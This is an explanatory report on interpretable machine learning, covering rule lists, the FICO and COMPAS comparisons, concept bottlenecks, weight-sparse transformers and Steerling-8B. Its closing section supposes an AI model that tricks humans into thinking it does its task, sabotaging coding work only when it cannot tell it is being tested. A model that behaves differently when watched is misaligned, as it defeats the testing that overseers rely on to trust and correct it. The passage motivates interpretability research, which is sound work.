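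The best-known explanation methods originated in universities, which doesn't fit the idea that companies promoted post-hoc explanation to protect their products. LIME and SHAP came from the University of Washington, and the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers came from Oxford. Most of Adebayo's co-authors on the scrambling tests, which produced some of the most damaging evidence against saliency maps, worked at Google.

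Companies have also built interpretable models and given them away. Caruana was at Microsoft when his group published the pneumonia study, and in 2019 Microsoft released InterpretML, free software that trains the same kind of additive model. It also includes LIME and SHAP for users who want to keep their black boxes. IBM's toolkit includes the rule-learning methods behind its entry in FICO's competition, and Google researchers helped develop the neural-network version of additive models. These companies earn most of their money from cloud computing, software and advertising, or in FICO's case from an established score. Giving away a method for building readable models therefore costs them little, but it could cost a firm whose only product is one secret formula much more.

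## Whether interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular data

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart that plotted learning methods by how well they predict and how easy they are to explain. Deep networks were at the accurate end, decision trees were at the explainable end, and the other methods lay on a smooth slope between them. Rudin objected that DARPA had not based the chart on data. Neither axis has units, and it isn't clear which versions of the methods the chart compares. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of interpretable models. Removing parts from a complicated model until it predicts badly can also produce such a slope.

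Some people who build readable models accept the trade-off anyway. In a 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand and that this limits how accurate a safe medical model can be. Rudin calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns. In slides for a 2021 talk at the Philadelphia Fed, she wrote that most methods are equally accurate on such data, "including sparse models". The two disagree less than it seems, because Caruana's examples of less accurate models were logistic regression, small trees and decision lists, and his group's additive models had matched the black boxes on the pneumonia data.

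### Old cases and new cases

On the training data, the trade-off is a mathematical fact. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of models and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{int}}$ the part of it that people can read. Then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{int}}} \hat{R}(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{R}(f)$$

where $\hat{R}(f)$ is the average error on the training cases. Every model in the smaller family is also in the larger one, so a designer who accepts the constraint can tie at best.

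A flexible model can fit the training cases at least as well as a readable one, but people need predictions for new cases, where it may do worse. Suppose the best possible readable model for a task would get 25% of new cases wrong, and the best possible model of any kind 22%. Training only approximates these models because it learns from a sample. With 500 cases, chance patterns in the sample might add 2 points to the readable model's error and 8 to the flexible model's, making the readable model more accurate, with 27% error against 30%. With 500,000 cases, these additions would almost vanish, and the flexible model's error would be about 3 points lower. The effect of requiring a readable model on accuracy therefore depends on the task and the amount of data, and people have to measure it.

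Rudin also objects that the chart treats the dataset as fixed. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables that went back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by studying its models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. This process produced the team's most accurate models, which were sparse. A black box might have gained as much from the corrected data, but it would have been less help in finding the mistakes.

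Sometimes the first readable model is much less accurate. Arya and colleagues describe a chip manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree to predict chip quality during etching, but an ordinary tree was not accurate enough. IBM's team used an accurate neural network to decide how much weight each training case should get, then retrained the tree, which improved its performance by about 13%. The tree highlighted certain pressures and acid concentrations, engineers began to control some of them more tightly, and the number of usable wafers rose by 1.3%. Much of the original loss in accuracy had come from how the tree was trained rather than from its size.

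### Searching for the best rule list

Most methods for learning rules are greedy, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would predict just as well. When a greedy list predicts badly, nobody can tell whether short lists are inadequate for the task or the program missed a good one. CORELS, which Rudin developed with Elaine Angelino, Margo Seltzer and others, removes this doubt by finding the list that minimises

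$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big] \; + \; \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

This is the general formula for interpretable models, with the number of rules as the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and there are 7,000 training cases, each rule has to prevent at least 70 errors to be worth including.

The search is hard because the order of the rules matters, so the number of possible lists grows very fast as lists get longer. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 970,200 ways to choose and order three of them, about 9 billion ways for five, and about $6 \times 10^{19}$ for ten. CORELS avoids checking them all by proving that large groups of lists cannot contain the best one.

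Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of cases, so its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. If another list begins with two rules that misclassify 36% of all cases, any list with that beginning has a total of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so the program can discard every such list. It can also ignore any list of more than 37 rules, because the penalty alone would exceed 0.37. When two beginnings use the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same cases, so the program keeps only the better one.

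With these shortcuts and some fast low-level code, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and prove that no other list had a lower total. The proof covers only the training cases, the conditions the designer supplied and the chosen $\lambda$, so other lists might do better on new people.

Point scores are similarly hard to build. Rudin mentions a medical collaborator who spent months trying to build one by adding, removing and rounding variables. The program RiskSLIM can find the best score, or one close to it, in a few minutes if there aren't too many variables.

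### Three rules and COMPAS

The list that CORELS found for Broward County predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

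COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use, is based on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that on the Florida data, COMPAS and the interpretable rule list had similar rates of each kind of error, so neither predicted more future arrests by producing more false alarms.

The simpler model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes, which seem to be common in COMPAS scores. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each item wrong, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of at least one error, because $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$. A form with only age, sex and prior offences has a 3% chance.

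The comparison between CORELS and COMPAS is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it with a learning algorithm, so a modern black box might have been more accurate. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned its rules from people in the same county as those it was tested on. Rudin partly answers the first objection by citing wider studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted many kinds of reoffending about equally well.

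Matching COMPAS is not a high standard. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward County data, while a linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. All these models predict arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. The rule list also treats young men differently from young women, but a court could see this from the first line and might refuse to use the list for that reason.

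### What happened in the FICO challenge

FICO's 2018 competition has become the best-known story about the trade-off. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain it, but one team broke the rules and submitted a fully interpretable model. Rudin, who was on that team at Duke University, also writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box.

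Other accounts are less dramatic. FICO's announcement of the winners described the task as building models with both high accuracy and explainability. The Duke team's first paper on its entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), states only that the challenge "did not necessarily ask for" a model interpretable as a whole. A machine-learning symposium in December 2017 launched what was probably the same challenge, and the symposium's programme promised benchmarks to encourage "interpretable learning algorithms".

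Like Duke, IBM entered a readable model, and it took first place with the two short rules described at the start of this report. New York University came second and received an honourable mention. Duke won a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award. FICO announced that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", which is an odd description of IBM's entry because it had only six conditions.

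IBM won first place on a score that depended only on how often data scientists guessed a model's output correctly (70%) and how quickly they did so (30%), so its model could have predicted repayment badly and still won.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the Duke team's longer account, contains the best evidence on accuracy. The team's model divides FICO's 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small scoring model for each group produces a probability of default, and a final formula combines the ten probabilities.

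The team also restricted the direction in which features could change the predicted risk. One feature is an outside estimate of creditworthiness, where higher is better. The model adds 0.782 points of risk if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 for everyone with a recorded estimate. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions and a total of 1.799, while an applicant with 78 gets only the last addition and a total of −0.326. The size of each addition was set in training, but none could be negative, so a better estimate never raises the predicted risk. Without such limits, a model may count a longer credit history against an applicant, which would be hard to explain and might break lending rules.

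Chen and colleagues compared their model with many others by dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They trained the other models twice, once on FICO's original numbers and once on yes-or-no features made from the same kind of cut-offs. XGBoost, in the table below, is a popular program that adds up many small trees.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, yes-or-no features | AUC, yes-or-no features |
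|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| CART tree | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four are too close to rank, since each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one test to the next. Preparing the data mattered more, raising the network's accuracy by nearly five points and XGBoost's by more than two. One likely reason is that FICO recorded missing values as −7, −8 or −9. A model that uses these as ordinary numbers might treat a missing credit estimate as a very bad one, while yes-or-no features can mark it as missing.

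The neural network in the table has nearly the same form as Duke's model, but each of its hidden units can use every feature, and its predicted risk can move in the wrong direction as a feature changes. Comparing the two is therefore close to a direct test of whether the constraints in Duke's model reduce accuracy. On these data they did not, since the neural network was no more accurate. The team's deeper networks, with up to eight layers, did no better.

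The people who ran this comparison had designed one of the models in it and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. But their 73.8% is close to IBM's figure of about 74% for the best model of any kind, so the entries probably did not include a much better black box.

Very short models did perform worse. IBM's method was 71.1% accurate in the Duke team's tests, between two and three points below the best result. Its AUC was only 0.621, because a set of yes-or-no rules cannot rank the people it approves. (This figure may be too low, since a yes-or-no model that is 71% accurate on evenly divided data should have an AUC of about 0.71 if ties count as half, as they usually do.) A lender that charges riskier customers more would need a ranking. Duke's model provides one, but it is much harder to understand than two rules, so the team built an interactive display for exploring it.

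### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin doesn't think these results are luck, or that nature is simple. Her explanation uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a family that predict about equally well:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $f^{*}$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable loss of accuracy, perhaps one percentage point. Breiman used the same idea to warn that a single good model is only one of many possible explanations of the data. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr used it to argue that a large set probably includes a model that people can read.

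A simplified version of the argument treats the readable models as random draws from the whole family. If a share $r$ of the family is in the Rashomon set and there are $m$ readable models, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is

$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

If there are 5,000 readable models and one model in every thousand is good, the chance that at least one readable model is good is more than 99%. If only one model in a million is good, the chance is about 0.5%. So a good readable model very likely exists when the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is large, but is far from assured when the set is small.

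However, readable models are not random draws. They tend to resemble one another, and they could all lie in a part of the family where every model predicts badly. The argument therefore also depends on the good models being varied and on at least some of them having a simple model close by. This is plausible for loan applications but not for rules about single pixels, since no short list of such rules behaves like a good image classifier.

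Noise helps to explain why Rashomon sets might be large in predicting loan defaults and arrests. Many people default because they later lose a job or fall ill, which no column in a loan application records. All the good models therefore reach the same accuracy limit, about 74% in FICO's data, and the noise hides the subtle patterns that only a complicated model could use.

Nobody can count every model in a large family, so analysts need indirect evidence that many of them are accurate. Rudin suggests that many probably are when very different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, perform about equally well. An analyst who sees this has a reason to look for an interpretable model, unless one of the tied algorithms, such as logistic regression, already produces one. Even when a simple, accurate model exists, finding it may require the kind of search that CORELS does.

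### Larger comparisons and pretrained networks

FICO's data and the Florida records are only two datasets, and critics of black boxes chose to write about both. Comparisons across more datasets are a better guide to whether interpretable models usually lose accuracy.

In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux tested several kinds of model on 45 tabular datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training cases, and found that random forests and boosted trees still beat neural networks. This supports Rudin's complaint about DARPA's chart, which put deep learning at the top without specifying the kind of data. But boosted trees are black boxes too, so the result does not settle whether interpretable models are as accurate.

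Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested that more directly in 2025. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, training 68,500 models to make the comparison fair. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. A black box can still be more accurate on a particular dataset, especially if the outcome depends on several features at once in a way that a separate curve for each feature cannot express.

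Pretrained networks are a newer challenge. The best known is TabPFN, and Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a much stronger version in *Nature* in January 2025. They trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables, each with its own hidden pattern, to fill in a missing column. A hospital, for example, can give it a table of past patients with known outcomes and new patients without them, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

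This weakens one of the main arguments for simple models. In the made-up example, the flexible model did worse because it had to learn everything from 500 cases. TabPFN has already learned what patterns in tables tend to look like, so it is less easily misled by chance patterns. Its advantage is greatest on small datasets, where interpretable models had seemed the safest choice. TabArena, a public benchmark also started in 2025, showed the same advantage on small datasets, though boosted trees remained strong competitors overall.

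These benchmarks show which method wins more clearly than how much a user would gain. TabArena ranks methods with a rating system borrowed from chess, and other comparisons rescale the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If one method has an AUC of 0.806 and another 0.801 on every dataset, the first wins every time, though a bank might hardly notice the difference. A bank choosing a model needs to know the gap on its own data, which it can measure by training both an additive model and a black box. Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone selling a black box to make this comparison and report how accurate interpretable models are.

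### The 2017 debate

Even if a black box is more accurate, a bank or hospital still has to decide whether it can trust the score. At a December 2017 symposium, part of the conference then called NIPS, researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (NeurIPS, 2017) lists three of the speakers. Caruana argued that interpretability was necessary, and LeCun argued that it was not.

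LeCun argued by analogy with medicine. According to one viewer of the recording, he pointed out that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug companies test a new drug in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong. Doctors prescribe the drug because it passed these tests, and few of them could explain its chemistry. LeCun thought people could come to trust a model in the same way, and said he would rather have good predictions than a good interpretation. He held to this view in a later conversation about AI in health care, quoted in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*, where he said that the solution was testing and clinical trials "more than explainability", and that people who ask for explanations often just need to find a system acceptable.

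Caruana replied by citing the pneumonia case, in which the networks did well on held-out patients but the asthma problem was visible only in a readable model. LeCun conceded that people have to be careful about how they test.

LeCun's example was a clinical trial, and the networks were never tested in one, so the concession matters less than it might seem. In a trial, doctors would follow the model's advice for some patients, and asthmatics sent home on that advice would lose the care that had protected them. The resulting deaths would count against the model. A test on old records, however large, can't show these deaths, because the asthmatics in those records had received that care.

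A trial might still miss the problem. Suppose that 2,000 patients take part, half of them treated on the model's advice, and that each half includes 50 people with asthma, or 5%. If the advice doubled their risk of dying from 6% to 12%, about six of the 50 would die instead of three. Chance could easily produce that difference, and nobody would notice it among more than a hundred deaths in each half without deciding beforehand to look at asthma. Some patients would also have died to provide the evidence, whereas reading the model harmed no one. Testing is a much better substitute for understanding in a game like Go, where a program can easily play millions of trial games without harming anyone.

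People can miss problems when they read a model. The doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma is serious, but they could not say whether the jump in risk at 67 was real. A trial can catch harm that nobody would have recognised in a graph. Caruana's example also doesn't prove that the hospital needed a readable model for its decisions, because a team could use a readable model to check the data and a black box to make the predictions. The pneumonia researchers were not willing to take that risk.

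In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same symposium, Lipton (2017) criticised both sides for not defining what they wanted. Researchers often said that doctors would refuse a black box, but few had asked doctors what they would accept instead. He also criticised the reply that human decisions are opaque too, since people who say this still expect others to explain themselves. He added that some complaints about neural networks apply to every model that learns from past cases. A linear model cannot distinguish causes from coincidences either, and the pneumonia project's logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern.

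## Whether image and language models can be interpretable by design

Unlike a loan table, a photograph or a paragraph has no columns with ready-made meanings, so a model has to build its own features from pixels or words. For such a model to be interpretable, some of the numbers it computes along the way must mean something to people, and its answer must depend on them. Gao, Meng and colleagues use this dependence as their test in their April 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A design passes if changing one of its readable parts directly changes the output. A saliency map fails because editing it doesn't change the network's output.

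### Prototype networks

A birdwatcher might identify a sparrow by saying that its head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that classifies photographs in a similar way. Rudin was one of the authors. They trained it on cropped photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a small patch of a training photograph. To classify a new bird, the network does the following:

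1. Its convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell contains a list of 128 to 512 numbers that summarises one area of the picture.
2. It measures the distance between each cell's list and the list for each of the 2,000 prototypes, and converts the distances into similarity scores.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score from anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

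If $d$ is the distance between a cell and a prototype, the similarity score is

$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and 0.31 gives about 1.4. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With those weights, the two prototypes would contribute 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.23 to the total for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.53 to the total for the Brewer's sparrow.

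Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Extra penalties make it more likely that each photograph has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and none close to those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the same species, so that it always has a picture to show the user. Finally, it adjusts the weights used in step 4.

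ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers. When Chen and colleagues combined several ProtoPNets, they were about as accurate as some of the best networks of the time. But combining three, for example, gives a reader 6,000 prototypes to check instead of 2,000.

A person can check the sum in step 4 as easily as a doctor's point score, but the similarity scores come from a deep network that nobody can follow. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) argues that the prototypes need explaining too. A user who sees two matching patches may not know whether the network matched them by colour, shape or something else. A cell's numbers can also depend on parts of the photograph outside the patch the user sees. *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Wickramanayake,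 Hsu and Lee, 2021) adds that ProtoPNet's designers measured its accuracy but not its interpretability.

### Concept bottleneck models

Words can be less ambiguous than patches. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ is a deep network that turns the picture $x$ into a score for each concept, and $f$ is a smaller model that turns the scores into a prediction. The idea is older than AlexNet, but ordinary deep networks overtook the early versions in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it using modern networks for $g$. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts that radiologists also use for grading. Another identified the 200 bird species using 112 attributes.

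They trained the models in three ways. The independent version trains $f$ on the true concepts, and the sequential version trains it on the concept scores that $g$ predicts. The joint version trains both parts at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors in the label $y_i$, $L_C$ penalises errors in each concept $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

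| Model | X-rays: root mean squared error in the grade | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists assess the same ten things when they assign a grade. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The models got only about 3% of the 112 bird attributes wrong, but that is still three or four mistakes per photograph.

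A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change the model's score for bone spurs, and the model will update its grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. When they used linear models to read the concepts from the ordinary network after training, they got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong. This supports building the concepts in from the start, although someone then has to label them in the training data. The step from concepts to prediction was also not always readable, since it was a logistic regression for birds but another small neural network for x-rays.

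A concept score can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "black wings" is usually 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores indicate black wings, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart, even if the difference comes from the shape of the beak. A reader would think the model had relied on wing colour. An expert who corrected 0.91 to 1 would erase this information and might make the prediction worse.

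Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the predicted concepts to improve the final prediction. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so an error in one concept counted very little compared with an error in the species. Some of the joint model's advantage over the other two may therefore come from leakage. The independent version's $f$ isn't trained on the predicted scores, so it can't learn to use information leaked through them. Its 24.0% error is probably a better indication of how much accuracy is lost by relying on the named concepts.

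*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc explanations to examine models for the same two tasks, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. That finding depends on explanation methods that can themselves be unfaithful. The case for leakage doesn't depend on those methods, because the models' design leaves room for extra information in the scores.

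Later designs add a side channel for information the named concepts don't capture. This can recover accuracy, but part of the decision then bypasses the concepts. Yutong Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsically interpretable, but acknowledge some loss of faithfulness.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make these connections readable instead of naming concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one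 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, a separate program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still make that choice when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

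The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit near the input detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit, which determines the closing mark. A researcher needed roughly a day of work to understand each of the three circuits that the team studied closely, and the team had picked circuits that looked simple.

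Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 symbols average 0.2, for example, but in 100 symbols only 0.02. When they tested long lists, the full model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because they used the circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen.

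The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the sparse models' nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the other circuits about 60 trillion. Better software could make sparse models more efficient. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for them would need so much space for wiring that it could never match the efficiency of chips for ordinary models. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be among the most capable.

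Making a model of a given size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, about the size of AlexNet. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), other researchers tested how readable the small models are by examining weights one at a time. They found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

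In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but showed that the search for circuits can give misleading results. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that completed a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this task. A circuit for the more sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. In another test, the full model was right 81% of the time on a new kind of sentence, but many of the circuits meant to explain it were almost always wrong.

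Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also froze the unused units at zero instead of at their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful than OpenAI's. Still, researchers run the search separately, after training, so its results are post-hoc explanations even though the model is sparse by design. They need the same faithfulness tests as any other post-hoc explanation.

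### Language models with built-in concepts

Yutong Gao and colleagues describe many other designs for language models, most of them tested only at small or moderate scale. One is the Backpack, which gives each word a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers) for its different senses. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, with weights that depend on the context. Researchers can change one sense of a word and know exactly how this will affect the sum, but the weights still come from a transformer they can't interpret. John Hewitt and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2023, needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary transformer with 124 million.

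The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It extends the concept bottleneck to general text. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how the company used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts. A transformer reads the text as usual, but a concept module then rewrites its final internal state as a sum:

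$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the labelled concepts, the second, $\hat{u}$, comes from concepts the model discovered itself, and the third, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from these three parts. If "bond" scores 10, 6 points might come from labelled concepts such as finance, 3 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder.

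On average, the labelled and discovered concepts together account for about 88% of the scores. This figure somewhat overstates how interpretable the model is, because the discovered concepts have no human labels and outnumber the labelled ones three to one. The rest of the scores come from a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Removing it would have brought the figure to 100%, but Guide Labs kept it because, even with tens of thousands of concepts, the model performed too much worse without it.

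The concepts have some control over what the model writes. The company tested this by strengthening a concept and having another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After extra training for this purpose, the text averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before that training, strengthening a concept made the text express it more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text was much worse, and strengthening some less common concepts had no effect.

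Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Steerling scored 46.4% and Meta's Llama 3 scored 65.4%. These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts lowered Steerling's scores, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

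### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

How much extra computation a small interpretable model needs to match an ordinary one matters less than how that multiple changes with size. Some developers might accept a model that always needs twice as much computation, but hardly any will if the multiple rises from two to ten to a hundred as models grow. Weight-sparse models already need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much, so matching a $100 million training run would cost $10–100 billion.

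Guide Labs tried to measure directly how the concept module's effect changes with scale, which few others have done. It trained pairs of models on the same data, with and without the module, using several amounts of computation. For the usual kind of language model, which writes from left to right, ten times as much computation reduced prediction error by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. The measured gap therefore narrowed with scale, but the concept library made up about 89% of the smallest models, which put them at an unusual disadvantage and exaggerated the improvement. For this reason, the company claims only that the concepts worsen predictions by a small amount that stays fixed with scale.

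The evidence supports this claim only for fairly small models. Training the largest ordinary models in the comparison took about $10^{20}$ operations, and training Steerling took about 760 times as many. Steerling's prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that Guide Labs had forecast from the smaller models. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

People who expect the gap to close can point out that a fixed library of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model. It was 4% of Steerling and would be less than 1% of a frontier model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and at keeping them separate from the discovered ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) similarly suggests that wider layers could make up for the performance lost in a design where only a few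 units are active at a time. Many large models already use very wide layers without a matching rise in computation. However, the paper's experiments used very small models.

The designs that sacrifice little accuracy or efficiency also leave most of the network unreadable. ProtoPNet, the concept bottlenecks and Steerling all put a readable last stage on top of a deep network. In Steerling, a person can see that "finance" raised the score for a word but not how the transformer detected that topic in the text. Weight-sparse training tries to make the whole calculation readable, and it requires by far the most compute. The evidence that large models can be made interpretable with little sacrifice therefore applies only to the last stage.

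Those who expect interpretable models to keep trailing can also point to competition between developers. Any constraint that uses computation leaves less for improving the model, so a developer who drops the constraint can stay ahead even if the gap never grows. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, a sparse model's circuits might be faithful but far too large for anyone to understand. They hope automated tools could help people understand large circuits, and they would rather build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn what to look for in frontier models. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the method,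 which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

None of this proves that a frontier model can't be interpretable. The argument about chips comes closest, but it concerns the efficiency of one design, and the idea that complex tasks can't be described simply is still a conjecture. The lack of a competitive interpretable model is weak evidence either way, because so few people have tried to build one at scale. Money is not the only obstacle, since Steerling's main training run would cost roughly $320,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The run used 320 chips for about three weeks, or 161,000 chip-hours. Training an ordinary model of the same size on the same data would cost about as much and would directly show the gap between the two at eight billion parameters, but Guide Labs did not report doing so.

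## How studying trained networks became part of AI safety research

No interpretable model competes with the largest language models, so people who worry about what those models might do have to study them as they are. Besides wrong answers, they worry that a capable model could pass its tests for a reason that stops applying once people rely on it. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* contrasts a model that runs an algorithm like "do the thing" with one that runs something like "trick the humans into thinking I'm doing the thing".

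Suppose a company gives a coding model 10,000 test tasks and finds no sabotage. The model may have no tendency to sabotage, or it may do so only when nothing in the task suggests a test. Another 10,000 tasks of the same kind would not show which is true. The pneumonia project had a milder version of this problem, since testing on held-out patients could not reveal what the networks had learned about asthma. A large enough clinical trial might have revealed it, but a model that can recognise a trial could pass that too. Examining how the model computes its answers might still show whether it would sabotage tasks outside of tests.

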